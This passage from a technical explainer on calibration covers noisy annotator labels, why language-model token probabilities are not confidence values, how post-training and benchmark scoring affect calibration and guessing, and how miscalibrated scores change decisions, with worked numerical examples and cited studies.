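Usually nobody knows the error rates, and they can't be estimated from one annotator's labels alone. Many "yes" labels could mean that the condition is common or that the annotator says "yes" too readily. Three annotators can be enough if they err independently. The frequencies of their eight possible answer patterns give seven independent numbers, as many as there are unknowns (two error rates for each annotator and the overall share of true "yes" cases). Two such annotators are enough if the cases fall into two groups with different shares of true "yes" answers, such as cases with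 high and low classifier scores.

Hanada and Futami tested this on four datasets about people, such as their incomes and credit defaults. They simulated two to four error-prone annotators, used their labels to fit a correction that assigns one value to each bin, and measured the ECE with the original labels:

| Dataset | Uncorrected ECE | Correction fitted to average noisy labels | Correction fitted to adjusted labels |
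|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 0.066 | 0.092 | 0.008 |
| CreditDefault | 0.084 | 0.091 | 0.015 |
| HMDA | 0.064 | 0.114 | 0.008 |
| MEPS | 0.107 | 0.106 | 0.024 |

Fitting to the noisy labels worsened calibration on three of the four datasets. Adjusting the labels was not always enough. On MEPS, temperature scaling with adjusted labels raised the ECE from 0.107 to 0.121, although the binned correction worked well there.

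In these simulations, each annotator had the same error rates on easy and hard cases with the same true answer, as the method assumes. Real errors tend to cluster on hard cases, so Hanada and Futami also used real crowd labels for CIFAR-10 pictures, reduced to animal or vehicle. Fitting to the average human label improved measured calibration against those labels and worsened it against the original ones. Fitting to the adjusted labels had the opposite effect.

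### Whether annotator shares are the right target

Tao and colleagues measure success against the annotators' labels, while Hanada and Futami measure it against a single true label that annotators may get wrong. Which measure is appropriate depends on the question being asked.

Sometimes the goal is to predict people's judgements themselves. If a platform wants to predict how severe users would find a comment, the share of annotators who call it severe measures this directly, provided the annotators resemble the users. A single distribution can still hide differences between groups. On the irony dataset, which records annotators' gender, Bisharat and colleagues found that a classifier that predicted the label distribution matched both men's and women's judgements better than one that predicted the majority label. The gap in how well it matched the two groups did not narrow, because it made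 the same prediction for both on each comment.

Other questions have an answer that doesn't depend on the annotators. A digit that someone wrote as a 7 is a 7, even if most readers take it for a 1. Similarly, the creators of CIFAR-10 searched for images by class name and shrank them afterwards, so the original labels partly reflect information that isn't visible in the small pictures. The CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the small pictures. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, point out that if the shares of annotators choosing each class were the true class probabilities, no classifier could have an error rate below a certain level. In a two-class version of the task, a vision transformer's error rate, about 0.05%, is below that level. The votes therefore overstate how uncertain the original class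 is, and a classifier calibrated to them would be underconfident about it. Lalor and colleagues had already noted in 2017 that moving a model's predictions towards the crowd's answers could make it worse if it was already better than the crowd.

In medicine, confusing the two kinds of target could be dangerous. If three of ten doctors call a skin lesion malignant, the chance of cancer isn't necessarily 30%. Suppose all ten believed it was 30%. None would vote "malignant" if they were choosing the likelier diagnosis, but all ten might if they voted that way whenever they thought a biopsy was worthwhile.

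Even if the doctors judge independently, the meaning of the vote depends on their error rates. With $a$ and $b$ as before, the odds of cancer after three votes out of ten are

$$\text{odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^3 \left(\frac{1-b}{1-a}\right)^7$$

Suppose 10% of such lesions are malignant, and three of ten doctors call this one malignant. That 30% share of votes can correspond to very different chances of cancer, depending on the doctors' error rates. If they wrongly call 5% of harmless lesions malignant and miss 10% of cancers, the chance is about 1 in 10,000, because a real cancer would almost always get more than three votes. If the rates are 2% and 60%, the chance is 97%, because a harmless lesion would almost never get three. These figures assume that the doctors make errors independently. Real doctors share training and tend to find the same lesions difficult,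 so the true values would be less extreme.

The skin-lesion results of Tao and colleagues don't resolve this, because their simulated annotators vote at fixed rates for each diagnosis. For every lesion with a consensus diagnosis of melanoma, about 73% of the votes are for melanoma, whether the case is textbook or borderline. A classifier calibrated to these votes would give the textbook case a confidence of about 0.73. If a hospital wants its classifier's confidence to match the chance of cancer, it has to fit and check that confidence against biopsy results. One result per lesion is enough, but doctors mostly biopsy lesions they find suspicious, so the results may not represent harmless-looking ones.

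## Confidence in the answers of language models

The classifiers discussed so far choose from a fixed list, so every possible answer has its own softmax value. A language model instead writes its answer as text. It computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it and repeats. These steps also give a probability for the complete answer, but this is not the probability that the answer is right.

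### Why the probability of a text is not a confidence value

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. The probability of an answer made of the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_m$ is the product

$$P(t_1 \dots t_m) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(t_i \mid t_1 \dots t_{i-1})$$

A right answer can have many wordings, which split the probability between them. If someone asks for the first president of the United States, a model might give "Washington" a probability of 0.5, "George Washington" 0.3 and "It was George Washington" 0.1. These add up to 0.9, but whichever one the model writes has at most 0.5. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver et al., 2024) compares this to a multiple-choice test where two options are synonyms, so a sensible model would split its probability between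 them. Long answers also get low probabilities, because each token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below 1. An answer of twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a probability of about 0.12.

Adjusting for length doesn't solve the problem. Kapoor and colleagues tested perplexity, which is based on the average log probability per token, on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Perplexity generally didn't predict whether an answer was right when the models had to write it themselves. When they could see the answer options, the softmax value of the chosen option helped predict whether it was right, and more so for more capable models.

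The training objective is another reason calibrated confidence is hard to learn. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers fit the model to a large body of text with log loss. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, but here it scores the probability of the next token, not the probability that a statement is true. If 30% of the texts on a subject repeat a popular mistake, the model with the lowest expected loss gives that mistake a probability of 30%.

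A model can have calibrated probabilities and still give mostly wrong answers. Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday. The best a model can do is give every date a probability of about 1/365, so the date it writes is right about once in 365 times. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but a reader sees only the date, without its probability. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a related result for facts without any pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

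One way around the wording problem is to ask the same question several times, group the answers by meaning, and use each group's share of the answers as the confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* finds that base models, which have only been pretrained, are well calibrated by this measure when they answer without first reasoning step by step. This holds even for models with a billion parameters or fewer. But the method takes a lot of computation. Kapoor and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and needed a second model to compare their meanings. In their tests, the resulting confidence could be well calibrated but was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

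Checking whether a model's samples agree catches only some errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, so the low agreement correctly indicated that the answers were unreliable. When they asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the model always answered 2 or 3. All ten answers were wrong, even though at least half of them agreed.

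### Calibration before and after post-training

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording. If each option has a letter, the answer is a single token and the softmax over the letters works as in any other classifier. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues tested models with up to 52 billion parameters this way in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of questions, provided they saw the options before answering. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, because the models chose that option too rarely.

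After pretraining, developers post-train a model to follow instructions, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers that people prefer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots GPT-4's calibration on the same part of MMLU before and after post-training. The model's confidence closely matched its accuracy before post-training, but it was much less well calibrated afterwards. The report gives no ECE, so the size of the change is hard to compare with other results. Lost knowledge is unlikely to explain the change, because the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of a series of exams.

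GPT-4 was much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, according to *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023). Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* offers evidence on which part of post-training harms calibration. It compares three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The base model and a version trained to imitate example answers, both trained with a proper loss, were fairly well calibrated. The third version was significantly miscalibrated. It had also been trained with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers and isn't a proper loss. These results cover only one family of models, but they fit the theory that a model's probabilities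 stay calibrated as long as training rewards calibrated predictions.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may harm calibration mostly by making a model's probabilities too extreme. Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF models seemed badly miscalibrated, but that a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three sets of questions. They cautioned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature can correct.

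### Making correctness labels

For answers in free text, developers need correctness labels, which record whether particular answers were right. A question-answering dataset contains a reference answer to each question, but not the answers that a given model will write. Developers therefore have to produce the labels themselves:

1. Collect questions with known answers.
2. Have the model answer them.
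3. Have a grader (a person, a program or another language model) mark each answer as right or wrong.
4. Train an estimator to predict the mark from the question and the answer.
5. Correct the estimator's output on a held-out set, for example with temperature scaling.

Kadavath and colleagues first tried a method that needed no training. They showed a model a question and an answer it had written earlier, asked whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the confidence. This confidence was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50% when the prompt contained no examples, but became reasonably well calibrated with twenty.

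They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. Each model wrote 30 answers per question. If 20 of them were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" and 10 with the label "I don't know". This amounts to a soft label, like the votes of many annotators on one picture, except that extra votes cost only computing time. The results for the largest model were as follows:

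| Test questions | AUC and Brier score, trained on trivia only | AUC and Brier score, trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86, 0.151 | 0.87, 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93, 0.194 | 0.99, 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.61, 0.431 | 0.85, 0.108 |
| Short Python programs | 0.69, 0.164 | 0.88, 0.109 |
| Maths word problems | 0.62, 0.200 | 0.75, 0.121 |

The arithmetic row shows that discrimination can carry over to a new task without calibration. After training on trivia alone, the model was very good at separating the arithmetic questions it could answer from those it couldn't, but its Brier score was almost five times as high as when it was also trained on arithmetic. When the task was to predict the last word of a passage, its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always outputting 0.5.

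A model can answer a question correctly most of the time without having the relevant knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit the AI researcher Owain Evans with the example of asking a model for a composite number between 1 and 100. About three quarters of these numbers are composite, so a model that picks any number in the range at random will usually be right.

Kapoor and colleagues examined how many graded answers a confidence estimator needs. They had small open models from the LLaMA-2 and Mistral families answer about 20,000 questions from 16 datasets, then trained a small number of extra weights in each model to predict which answers were right. Training on 1,000 graded answers worked almost as well as training on 20,000, and the gains became small after about 5,000. The pretrained model already contains most of the information the estimator needs, so the estimator mainly learns from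 the labels how to use that information.

Such an estimator learns, in part, which topics are difficult. To test this, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with other, incorrect ones but kept the original marks. An estimator trained on these data could learn only from the questions. It did surprisingly well, but clearly worse than one trained on the real answers, so the latter must also have learned from the answers.

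### Graders that err and labels that go out of date

Marking thousands of free-text answers by hand is slow, so researchers often use a language model to grade them. Kapoor and colleagues checked their model's grading against human grading and found it a good substitute. But Kalai and colleagues warn that such a grader may sometimes accept a confident bluff.

The formula for unreliable annotators from the previous section also applies to graders. Suppose a grader accepts 98% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If a share $m$ of a model's answers is right, the grader will accept a share of

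$$0.10 + 0.88\,m$$

This is 0.89 for easy questions with $m = 0.9$, which is almost correct, but 0.28 for hard questions with $m = 0.2$, which is too high. An estimator trained on these marks will therefore be overconfident mainly on the questions where the model is usually wrong. Programs that compare an answer with the reference text character by character make the opposite mistake, because they reject right answers that are worded unexpectedly.

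Correctness labels, unlike the labels on photographs, also go out of date when the model changes. Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions of a certain kind and its successor on 85%. An estimator that learned the value 0.70 from the old answers will be underconfident by 15 percentage points on the new ones.

But the labels are less specific to one model than this example suggests. In Kapoor and colleagues' tests, an estimator built on Mistral 7B separated LLaMA-2 7B's right answers from its wrong ones better than an estimator built on LLaMA-2 7B. Kadavath and colleagues had found that training a model on its own results helped slightly. The Mistral result concerns only ranking, and an estimator that ranks a new model's answers well can still be wrong about how many are right. Developers can probably reuse an old estimator to rank answers, but they need some fresh labels to correct its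 overall confidence.

### Scores that reward guessing

Even if a model has good internal probabilities, its answers may not reflect them, because of how developers score it. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best answer is right with probability $q$, giving it scores $q$ points on average, while abstaining scores 0. Guessing is therefore better than abstaining whenever $q$ is above 0.

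Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, where $t$ is a confidence threshold that the instructions state openly. The expected score of an answer is then

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if $q$ is greater than $t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

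Suppose a test has 100 questions. On 60 of them a model has a 90% chance of being right, and on the other 40 a chance of 20%. The expected scores depend on whether it guesses on the hard ones:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Abstains on the 40 hard questions | Guesses on them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 62 |
| 1 (threshold 0.5) | 48 | 24 |
| 3 (threshold 0.75) | 36 | −52 |

Without a penalty for errors, the guessing model ranks higher, although it makes 38 errors on average and the other model makes 6. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still grade "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up facts. They argue that adding a few tests for made-up facts won't change much while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses.

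The arithmetic is correct, but it is harder to show that it explains why models keep guessing. That explanation assumes that developers train and select models largely for their benchmark scores, and Kalai and colleagues don't test whether models trained under different scoring would guess less. A fixed penalty is also somewhat arbitrary because the harm from an error varies between uses, which is one reason they want the question to state the threshold. A tester can then vary the threshold and check whether the model's behaviour changes with it. If a model answers at a threshold of 0.75 but abstains at 0.9, the tester can infer that its confidence is between the two.

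### Rewards for stated confidence

Developers can also have the model state its confidence as a number and reward it for the accuracy of that number. The reward that Damani and colleagues use, the earlier counterexample to Nair and Sinaga, is correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence. The model earns the most on average, $q^2$, by stating its true chance $q$ of being right. If an answer has a 20% chance of being right, stating 0.2 earns 0.04 on average and stating 0.9 earns −0.45. If the chance is 80%, stating 0.8 earns 0.64 and stating 0.3 earns 0.39.

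Unlike the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose, this reward doesn't train a model to abstain. The value $q^2$ is never negative, so even a poor guess is worth making if its stated confidence is low. The user sees both the guess and the confidence, and can apply their own threshold.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the HotpotQA questions and, separately, on maths problems. They removed one or both of the relevant passages from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. The table gives the ECE of the confidence that accompanied the answers:

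| Training | HotpotQA | Maths | Six other question sets, after training on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Reward for right answers and calibrated confidence | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the model rewarded only for correct answers got 37% of the questions wrong. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, and its AUC was 0.50. One would expect these values from a model that assigns about 100% confidence to every answer.

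The confidence reward barely lowered accuracy on maths either. The model got 72.7% of the problems right, compared with 72.9% with the ordinary reward. The second model in the third row did almost as well on the training tasks, but using it means training and running another full-sized language model.

The model with the confidence reward also writes an analysis of its doubts before it states its confidence, but most of the improvement in ECE came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues left this analysis out, the ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, while the average output fell from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the ordinary model for the same kind of analysis only reduced its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34.

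Token probabilities are a poor substitute in models that reason before answering. Such a model usually settles on an answer during its reasoning, so the tokens of its final answer get high probabilities whether or not the answer is right. On HotpotQA these probabilities had an ECE of 0.36. But they ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly better than the stated confidence did, with an AUC of 0.72 compared with 0.69, so a correction on held-out data might make them useful.

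During training of this kind, the labels also stay up to date, because a program grades each new answer as the model changes. Damani and colleagues suggest that adjusting confidence to match the model's improving accuracy may make that confidence more robust on new tasks. But this works only where a program can grade the answers. Damani and colleagues compared text strings on HotpotQA and used a checker for mathematical answers. Few such checkers exist for legal advice or medical explanations.

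An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. On these questions, the model also gave high confidence to answers that contradict one another. If only one of several answers can be right, their confidences should add up to at most 1, but the sums were often higher. The sums were still closer to 1 than those of the model trained with the ordinary reward.

### Guessing and overconfidence in late 2026

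Researchers are still studying overconfidence, as the title of *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) indicates. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes using a model's pretrained version to correct the post-trained version's confidence, without changing either version's parameters. It also warns that better calibration may lead users to trust answers that can still be wrong.

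A language model's accuracy doesn't show how often it guesses, because accuracy is the same whether the model abstains on the questions it can't answer or answers them wrongly. For example, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, a November 2026 article by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in factual knowledge, but it measures this by accuracy on the AA-Omniscience test, so the ranking doesn't show which model guesses more often.

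A guessing rate does show the difference. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and abstentions. But it isn't a calibration error, because it doesn't use the model's confidence values. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 24 wrong and abstains on 16. Its guessing rate is 24 out of 40, or 60%. If it gives each of its 84 answers a confidence of 0.71, it is perfectly calibrated, since 71% of them are right. Another model answers 40 correctly, gets 3 wrong and abstains on 57, so its guessing rate is 5%. If it gives each of its 43 answers a confidence of 0.99, it is overconfident by 6 points, since only 93% of them are right. A guessing rate shows how readily a model answers when it doesn't know the fact, but a separate test is needed to find out how often answers given with 90% confidence are right.

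### How calibration depends on the reference

Many researchers now use language models instead of human annotators, and ask the models for a confidence with each label. In this use, even what counts as a correct label is unsettled. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 4, label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They used 12 versions of the task, which differed in whether the models judged both questions together, saw tweets singly or in groups of six, and had to state a confidence from 0% to 100%. Each model labelled every tweet three times in each version.

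Reiter and colleagues then compared the same confidence values with four references:

| Reference for a "right" label | ECE |
|---|---|
| The same model's label in another run | 0.074 to 0.096 |
| The same model's label in another version of the task | 0.050 to 0.059 |
| One human annotator | 0.218 for offensive language, 0.163 for hate speech |
| The majority of human annotators | 0.160 for offensive language, 0.111 for hate speech |

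The models are fairly well calibrated when measured against the first two references, but badly calibrated against the third. Reiter and colleagues write that confidence is closest to the models' repeated outputs, but ECE is lowest for another version of the task, possibly because repeated runs agreed more often than the models' confidence implied, while changing the task lowered agreement to about the stated level.

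A researcher who discards labels with low confidence will therefore mostly keep labels that the model would give again, and human readers may still disagree with many of them. To predict human judgements, the researcher has to collect some and measure calibration against them. Whether to use individual votes or the majority depends on the purpose, as it does for human annotation generally. Offensiveness is a matter of judgement, so the gap between the model's repeated answers and human judgements may be smaller for questions with a single factual answer.

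The confidence values also depended on how Reiter and colleagues asked for them. All seven models produced lower values when given tweets in groups of six, with an average drop of 6.6 percentage points for offensive language. Asking for a confidence value also raised the share of tweets that the models labelled offensive by 2.3 percentage points. A correction fitted with one prompt may therefore fail with another, even if the model and the tweets stay the same.

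## When a miscalibrated score changes the best decision

A wrong confidence value does harm only if someone acts on it and would have acted differently given the right one. Decision analysis can show when that happens and how much harm it does.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a model gives each case in a screening programme a probability $p$ of being positive. For a yes-or-no question this is just another way of writing the answer and its confidence, since a $p$ of 0.05 means "no" with confidence 0.95. A needless follow-up costs 1, a missed case costs 9, and correct decisions cost nothing. Following up then has an expected cost of $1-p$, and not following up costs $9p$. Following up is cheaper when $p$ is above 0.1. In general, the threshold is

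$$t = \frac{C_{\text{needless}}}{C_{\text{needless}} + C_{\text{missed}}}$$

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a decision rule that allows correct decisions, as well as errors, to have costs or benefits. The best decision can be to act as if the less likely class were true. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

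Doctors use the same rule. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) builds on a classic model in which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds $1/(1+B/H)$, where $B$ is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and $H$ the net harm of treating a healthy one. We can also use the rule to infer $B/H$ from someone's threshold. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

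### What a wrong score costs

For 100 cases with a true probability of 0.15, following up all of them gives a loss of 85, or 1 for each needless follow-up. Following up none gives a loss of 135, or 9 for each of the 15 missed cases. If the classifier scores these cases at 0.05, nobody follows them up, and the loss is 50 higher than it would have been with an accurate score.

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, give a formula for this loss. If $c$ is the true share of positives among cases with a given score, the loss per case is

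$$(C_{\text{needless}} + C_{\text{missed}})\,|c - t|$$

when the score and $c$ lie on different sides of the threshold, and zero otherwise. In the example it is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 per case. Some other combinations, with the same costs:

| True share of positives | Reported score | Decision | Loss per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.05 | No follow-up | 50 |
| 0.15 | 0.90 | Follow-up | 0 |
| 0.11 | 0.09 | No follow-up | 10 |
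| 0.02 | 0.20 | Follow-up | 80 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | No follow-up | 500 |

A score 75 points too high causes no loss here, while one 2 points too low causes a loss of 10. The ECE ignores the threshold, so it is a poor guide to the loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues checked this with six pretrained models, 14 hate-speech datasets and 11 thresholds. Their estimate of the loss explained 88% of the variation in how much recalibration by isotonic regression helped. The ECE and three similar measures were hardly correlated with the benefit. According to Hullman and colleagues, the ECE puts an upper limit on the loss in any task with bounded payoffs, but the limit is loose.

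When a decision depends on a fixed threshold, calibration should be checked near that threshold. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* proves that, if a score rises with the true risk, no recalibration can make it more useful once it is calibrated at the threshold. *A local outpatient practice-level prediction model for short-term psychiatric emergency presentation* describes a model whose developers judged the harm of a false alarm to be about one eleventh of the benefit of a true one, which implies a threshold of roughly 8%. Predicted and observed risks agreed well between 0 and 3%, but less well at higher risks, the range that includes the threshold.

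### When miscalibration costs nothing

Some uses need only the order of the scores. A fraud team that can investigate 50 payments a day takes the 50 with the highest scores, and halving every score leaves the list unchanged. A distortion that differs between cases can change the list. If the scores are too low for one branch's customers and correct for another's, the list can leave out payments from the first branch that are more likely to be fraudulent than some it includes.

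Miscalibration can also matter little when choosing between models. In *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models*, poor calibration in some patient groups reduced the benefit of using a model, but it had little effect on the difference in benefit between models that were miscalibrated to a similar degree.

Tuning the threshold on real outcomes also removes the problem. If a score always reports a third of the true risk, for example, a cut-off of 0.033 leads to the same decisions as a threshold of 0.1 on the true probability. Elkan recommends finding the best cut-off by experiment for naive Bayes classifiers, whose probabilities are usually too extreme although they tend to rank cases correctly. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that such a cut-off removes all the loss from miscalibration if the true share of positives never falls as the score rises. But finding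 it takes the same labelled outcome data as recalibrating.

### When costs differ or change

A tuned cut-off fits only one ratio of costs. Elkan's card-payment example has a different ratio for every payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment brings the bank $20, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20, approving a fraudulent payment of $x$ dollars costs $x$, and approving a legitimate one earns $0.02x$. The bank should refuse when the probability of fraud exceeds

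$$\frac{20 + 0.02x}{40 + 1.02x}$$

This is 40% for a payment of $10, 15% for $100 and 4% for $1,000. A bank that applies this rule needs correct probabilities over most of the range from 2% to 50%.

The best threshold also varies between patients. In the model of Djulbegovic and colleagues, the threshold for treating a suspected blood clot is proportional to the weight a patient gives to bleeding, the main harm of the treatment. Each patient can apply their own threshold to a calibrated score without any new outcome data, whereas with a distorted score someone would have to tune a separate cut-off for each set of preferences.

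A developer often doesn't know who will use a model. For this situation, Gopalan and Hu describe an error measure called the calibration decision loss, which is the most that anyone could lose by trusting the score in any decision task with payoffs between 0 and 1. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) considers a single decision maker, for whom calibration matters only where the best action changes.

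True probabilities are also easier to update. Suppose a disease becomes more common but patients with and without it look the same as before. Elkan's adjustment is equivalent to multiplying the score's odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old. If the share of sick patients rises from 5% to 10%, a score of 0.10 becomes 0.19. The adjusted score is correct only if the original 0.10 was correct.

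### Rare severe errors

If missing a case is 999 times as bad as a needless follow-up, follow-up is the better choice when the risk is above 0.001. Suppose 100,000 people each have a true risk of 0.002, but their score is 0.0005. Using the score, we would follow up nobody and miss 200 cases, which is as bad as 199,800 needless follow-ups. Following up everyone would lead to only 99,800 needless follow-ups. The ECE for these people is only 0.0015. Checking such small probabilities takes very many labels, as the earlier calculations for 99.9% confidence showed.

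Repeating rare cases in training, a remedy discussed earlier, can inflate scores many times over. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts large coronary aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels. Before correction, the model trained this way predicted more than 18 times as many aneurysms as occurred. Shifting all the predictions by a constant on the log-odds scale corrected the average, but the 95% confidence interval for the actual number of aneurysms still included both half and twice the number predicted.

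An inflated score can be worse than having no model. Medical researchers often measure this by net benefit, which *Extensions to decision curve analysis* defines as

$$\frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have a condition, the threshold is 0.1, and the model scores everyone above 0.1. The net benefit of using the model is 0.01 − 0.99/9 = −0.10, compared with 0 for following up nobody. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* describes the opposite failure, where using the model can be worse than treating everyone because the scores are far too low and the condition is common.

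### Handing doubtful cases to a person

Many systems accept a model's answer if its confidence is high and pass the case to a person if it is low. Suppose a review costs $r$, an error costs $L$, and the person gets a share $e$ of the reviewed cases wrong. Accepting an answer with confidence $p$ costs $(1-p)L$ on average and a review costs $r + eL$, so the system should hand over when

$$p < 1 - e - \frac{r}{L}$$

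With a review cost of 2, an error cost of 40 and a reviewer who makes no mistakes, the threshold is 0.95. If the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.85. The relevant error rate is the reviewer's rate on the cases they would receive, which are often the hard ones.

Classifier B from the first section gave 600 answers a confidence of 0.95, but only 90% of them were right. With the error-free reviewer, the system accepts all 600 answers, and the 60 errors cost 2,400. Reviewing all 600 would have cost 1,200. Miscalibration raises the cost here because the system compares confidence with a fixed threshold.

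If the company instead has staff to review 400 of the 1,000 answers, it hands over the 400 with the lowest confidence, and correcting B changes nothing. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) examines this kind of handover, where the share of accepted answers is fixed. A correction that keeps the answers in the same order of confidence doesn't change which ones are accepted. Temperature scaling can change the order slightly when there are more than two classes, but in the paper's tests on CIFAR-100 it improved the ECE and left the accuracy of the accepted answers almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks helped most, because it changed the ranking.

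To limit the error rate among accepted answers, a company can choose the threshold from held-out outcomes. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) analyses a procedure for this. A stricter threshold doesn't always lower the error rate, since it may remove a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. The chosen threshold also depends on new cases resembling the held-out ones. Rabanser and Papernot found that as test images became more damaged, the accepted answers fell further short of what a perfect ranking would achieve.

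### Combining several scores

If two hospitals use different models and put their patients on one waiting list, both models' scores must be on the same scale. If one model gives a score of 0.05 to a patient whose true risk is 0.15, that patient will wait behind someone the other model correctly scores at 0.06. This can happen even if each model ranks its own patients perfectly.

Combining two scores for the same case is harder, even if both are calibrated. Suppose a person and a model each estimate the probability that the answer to a question is "yes", with these results for 35 cases:

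| Person | Model | Cases | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 27 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 3 | No |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 3 | No |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | Yes |

The person and the model are both perfectly calibrated. The person gives 30 cases a 0.9 probability of "yes", and 27 of them are "yes". The person gives another five cases a probability of 0.4, and two of those are "yes". The same is true of the model. Each alone would answer 30 cases correctly. Averaging their probabilities, or following whichever is more confident, gives only 27 correct answers.

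*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for combining predictors' calibrated probabilities into yes-or-no answers can be less accurate than the worst predictor alone, unless it practically always follows the same predictor. The rule can safely follow a different predictor when that one is completely certain, because a calibrated probability of exactly 0 or 1 can't be wrong. Otherwise, guaranteeing that the rule does at least as well as the worst predictor requires something more, such as independent predictions or data on how the predictions and outcomes occur together.

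### When the person knows something the model does not

Suppose 100 patients have a calibrated score of 0.15, but 50 of them have a true risk of 0.02 and the other 50 have a true risk of 0.28. If following up a healthy patient has a loss of 1 and missing a sick one has a loss of 9, following up all 100 gives an expected loss of 85. A doctor who can tell the two groups apart would follow up only the higher-risk group, which reduces the expected loss to 45. Recalibrating the score alone can't achieve this reduction, because all 100 patients would still share the same score.

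Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, ask whether a rational person can combine such knowledge with a calibrated score to make the best possible decisions. They consider yes-or-no decisions in which the right choice has the higher value. The person forms their own confidence before seeing the model's. "Rational" means that a person who would act at a given pair of confidences would also act if both were higher.

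They prove that in some situations no rational person can make the best decisions, even though the model is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence rises with the true frequency. The 35 cases above are an example. The best rule is to answer "yes" when both confidences are 0.4 and "no" when only one is 0.9. It gives the right answer in all 35 cases, but nobody who takes higher confidence as a reason for "yes" would use it. The best rational rule is to answer "yes" only when both confidences are 0.9, which is right in 33 cases.

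The theorem applies even to a model that outputs the exact probability given everything it can observe. But it only shows that such situations exist, not that they are common or that the losses are large. In the example, the loss is two cases in 35.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose a further property, human alignment. For confidences $h$ of the person and $b$ of the model, it requires

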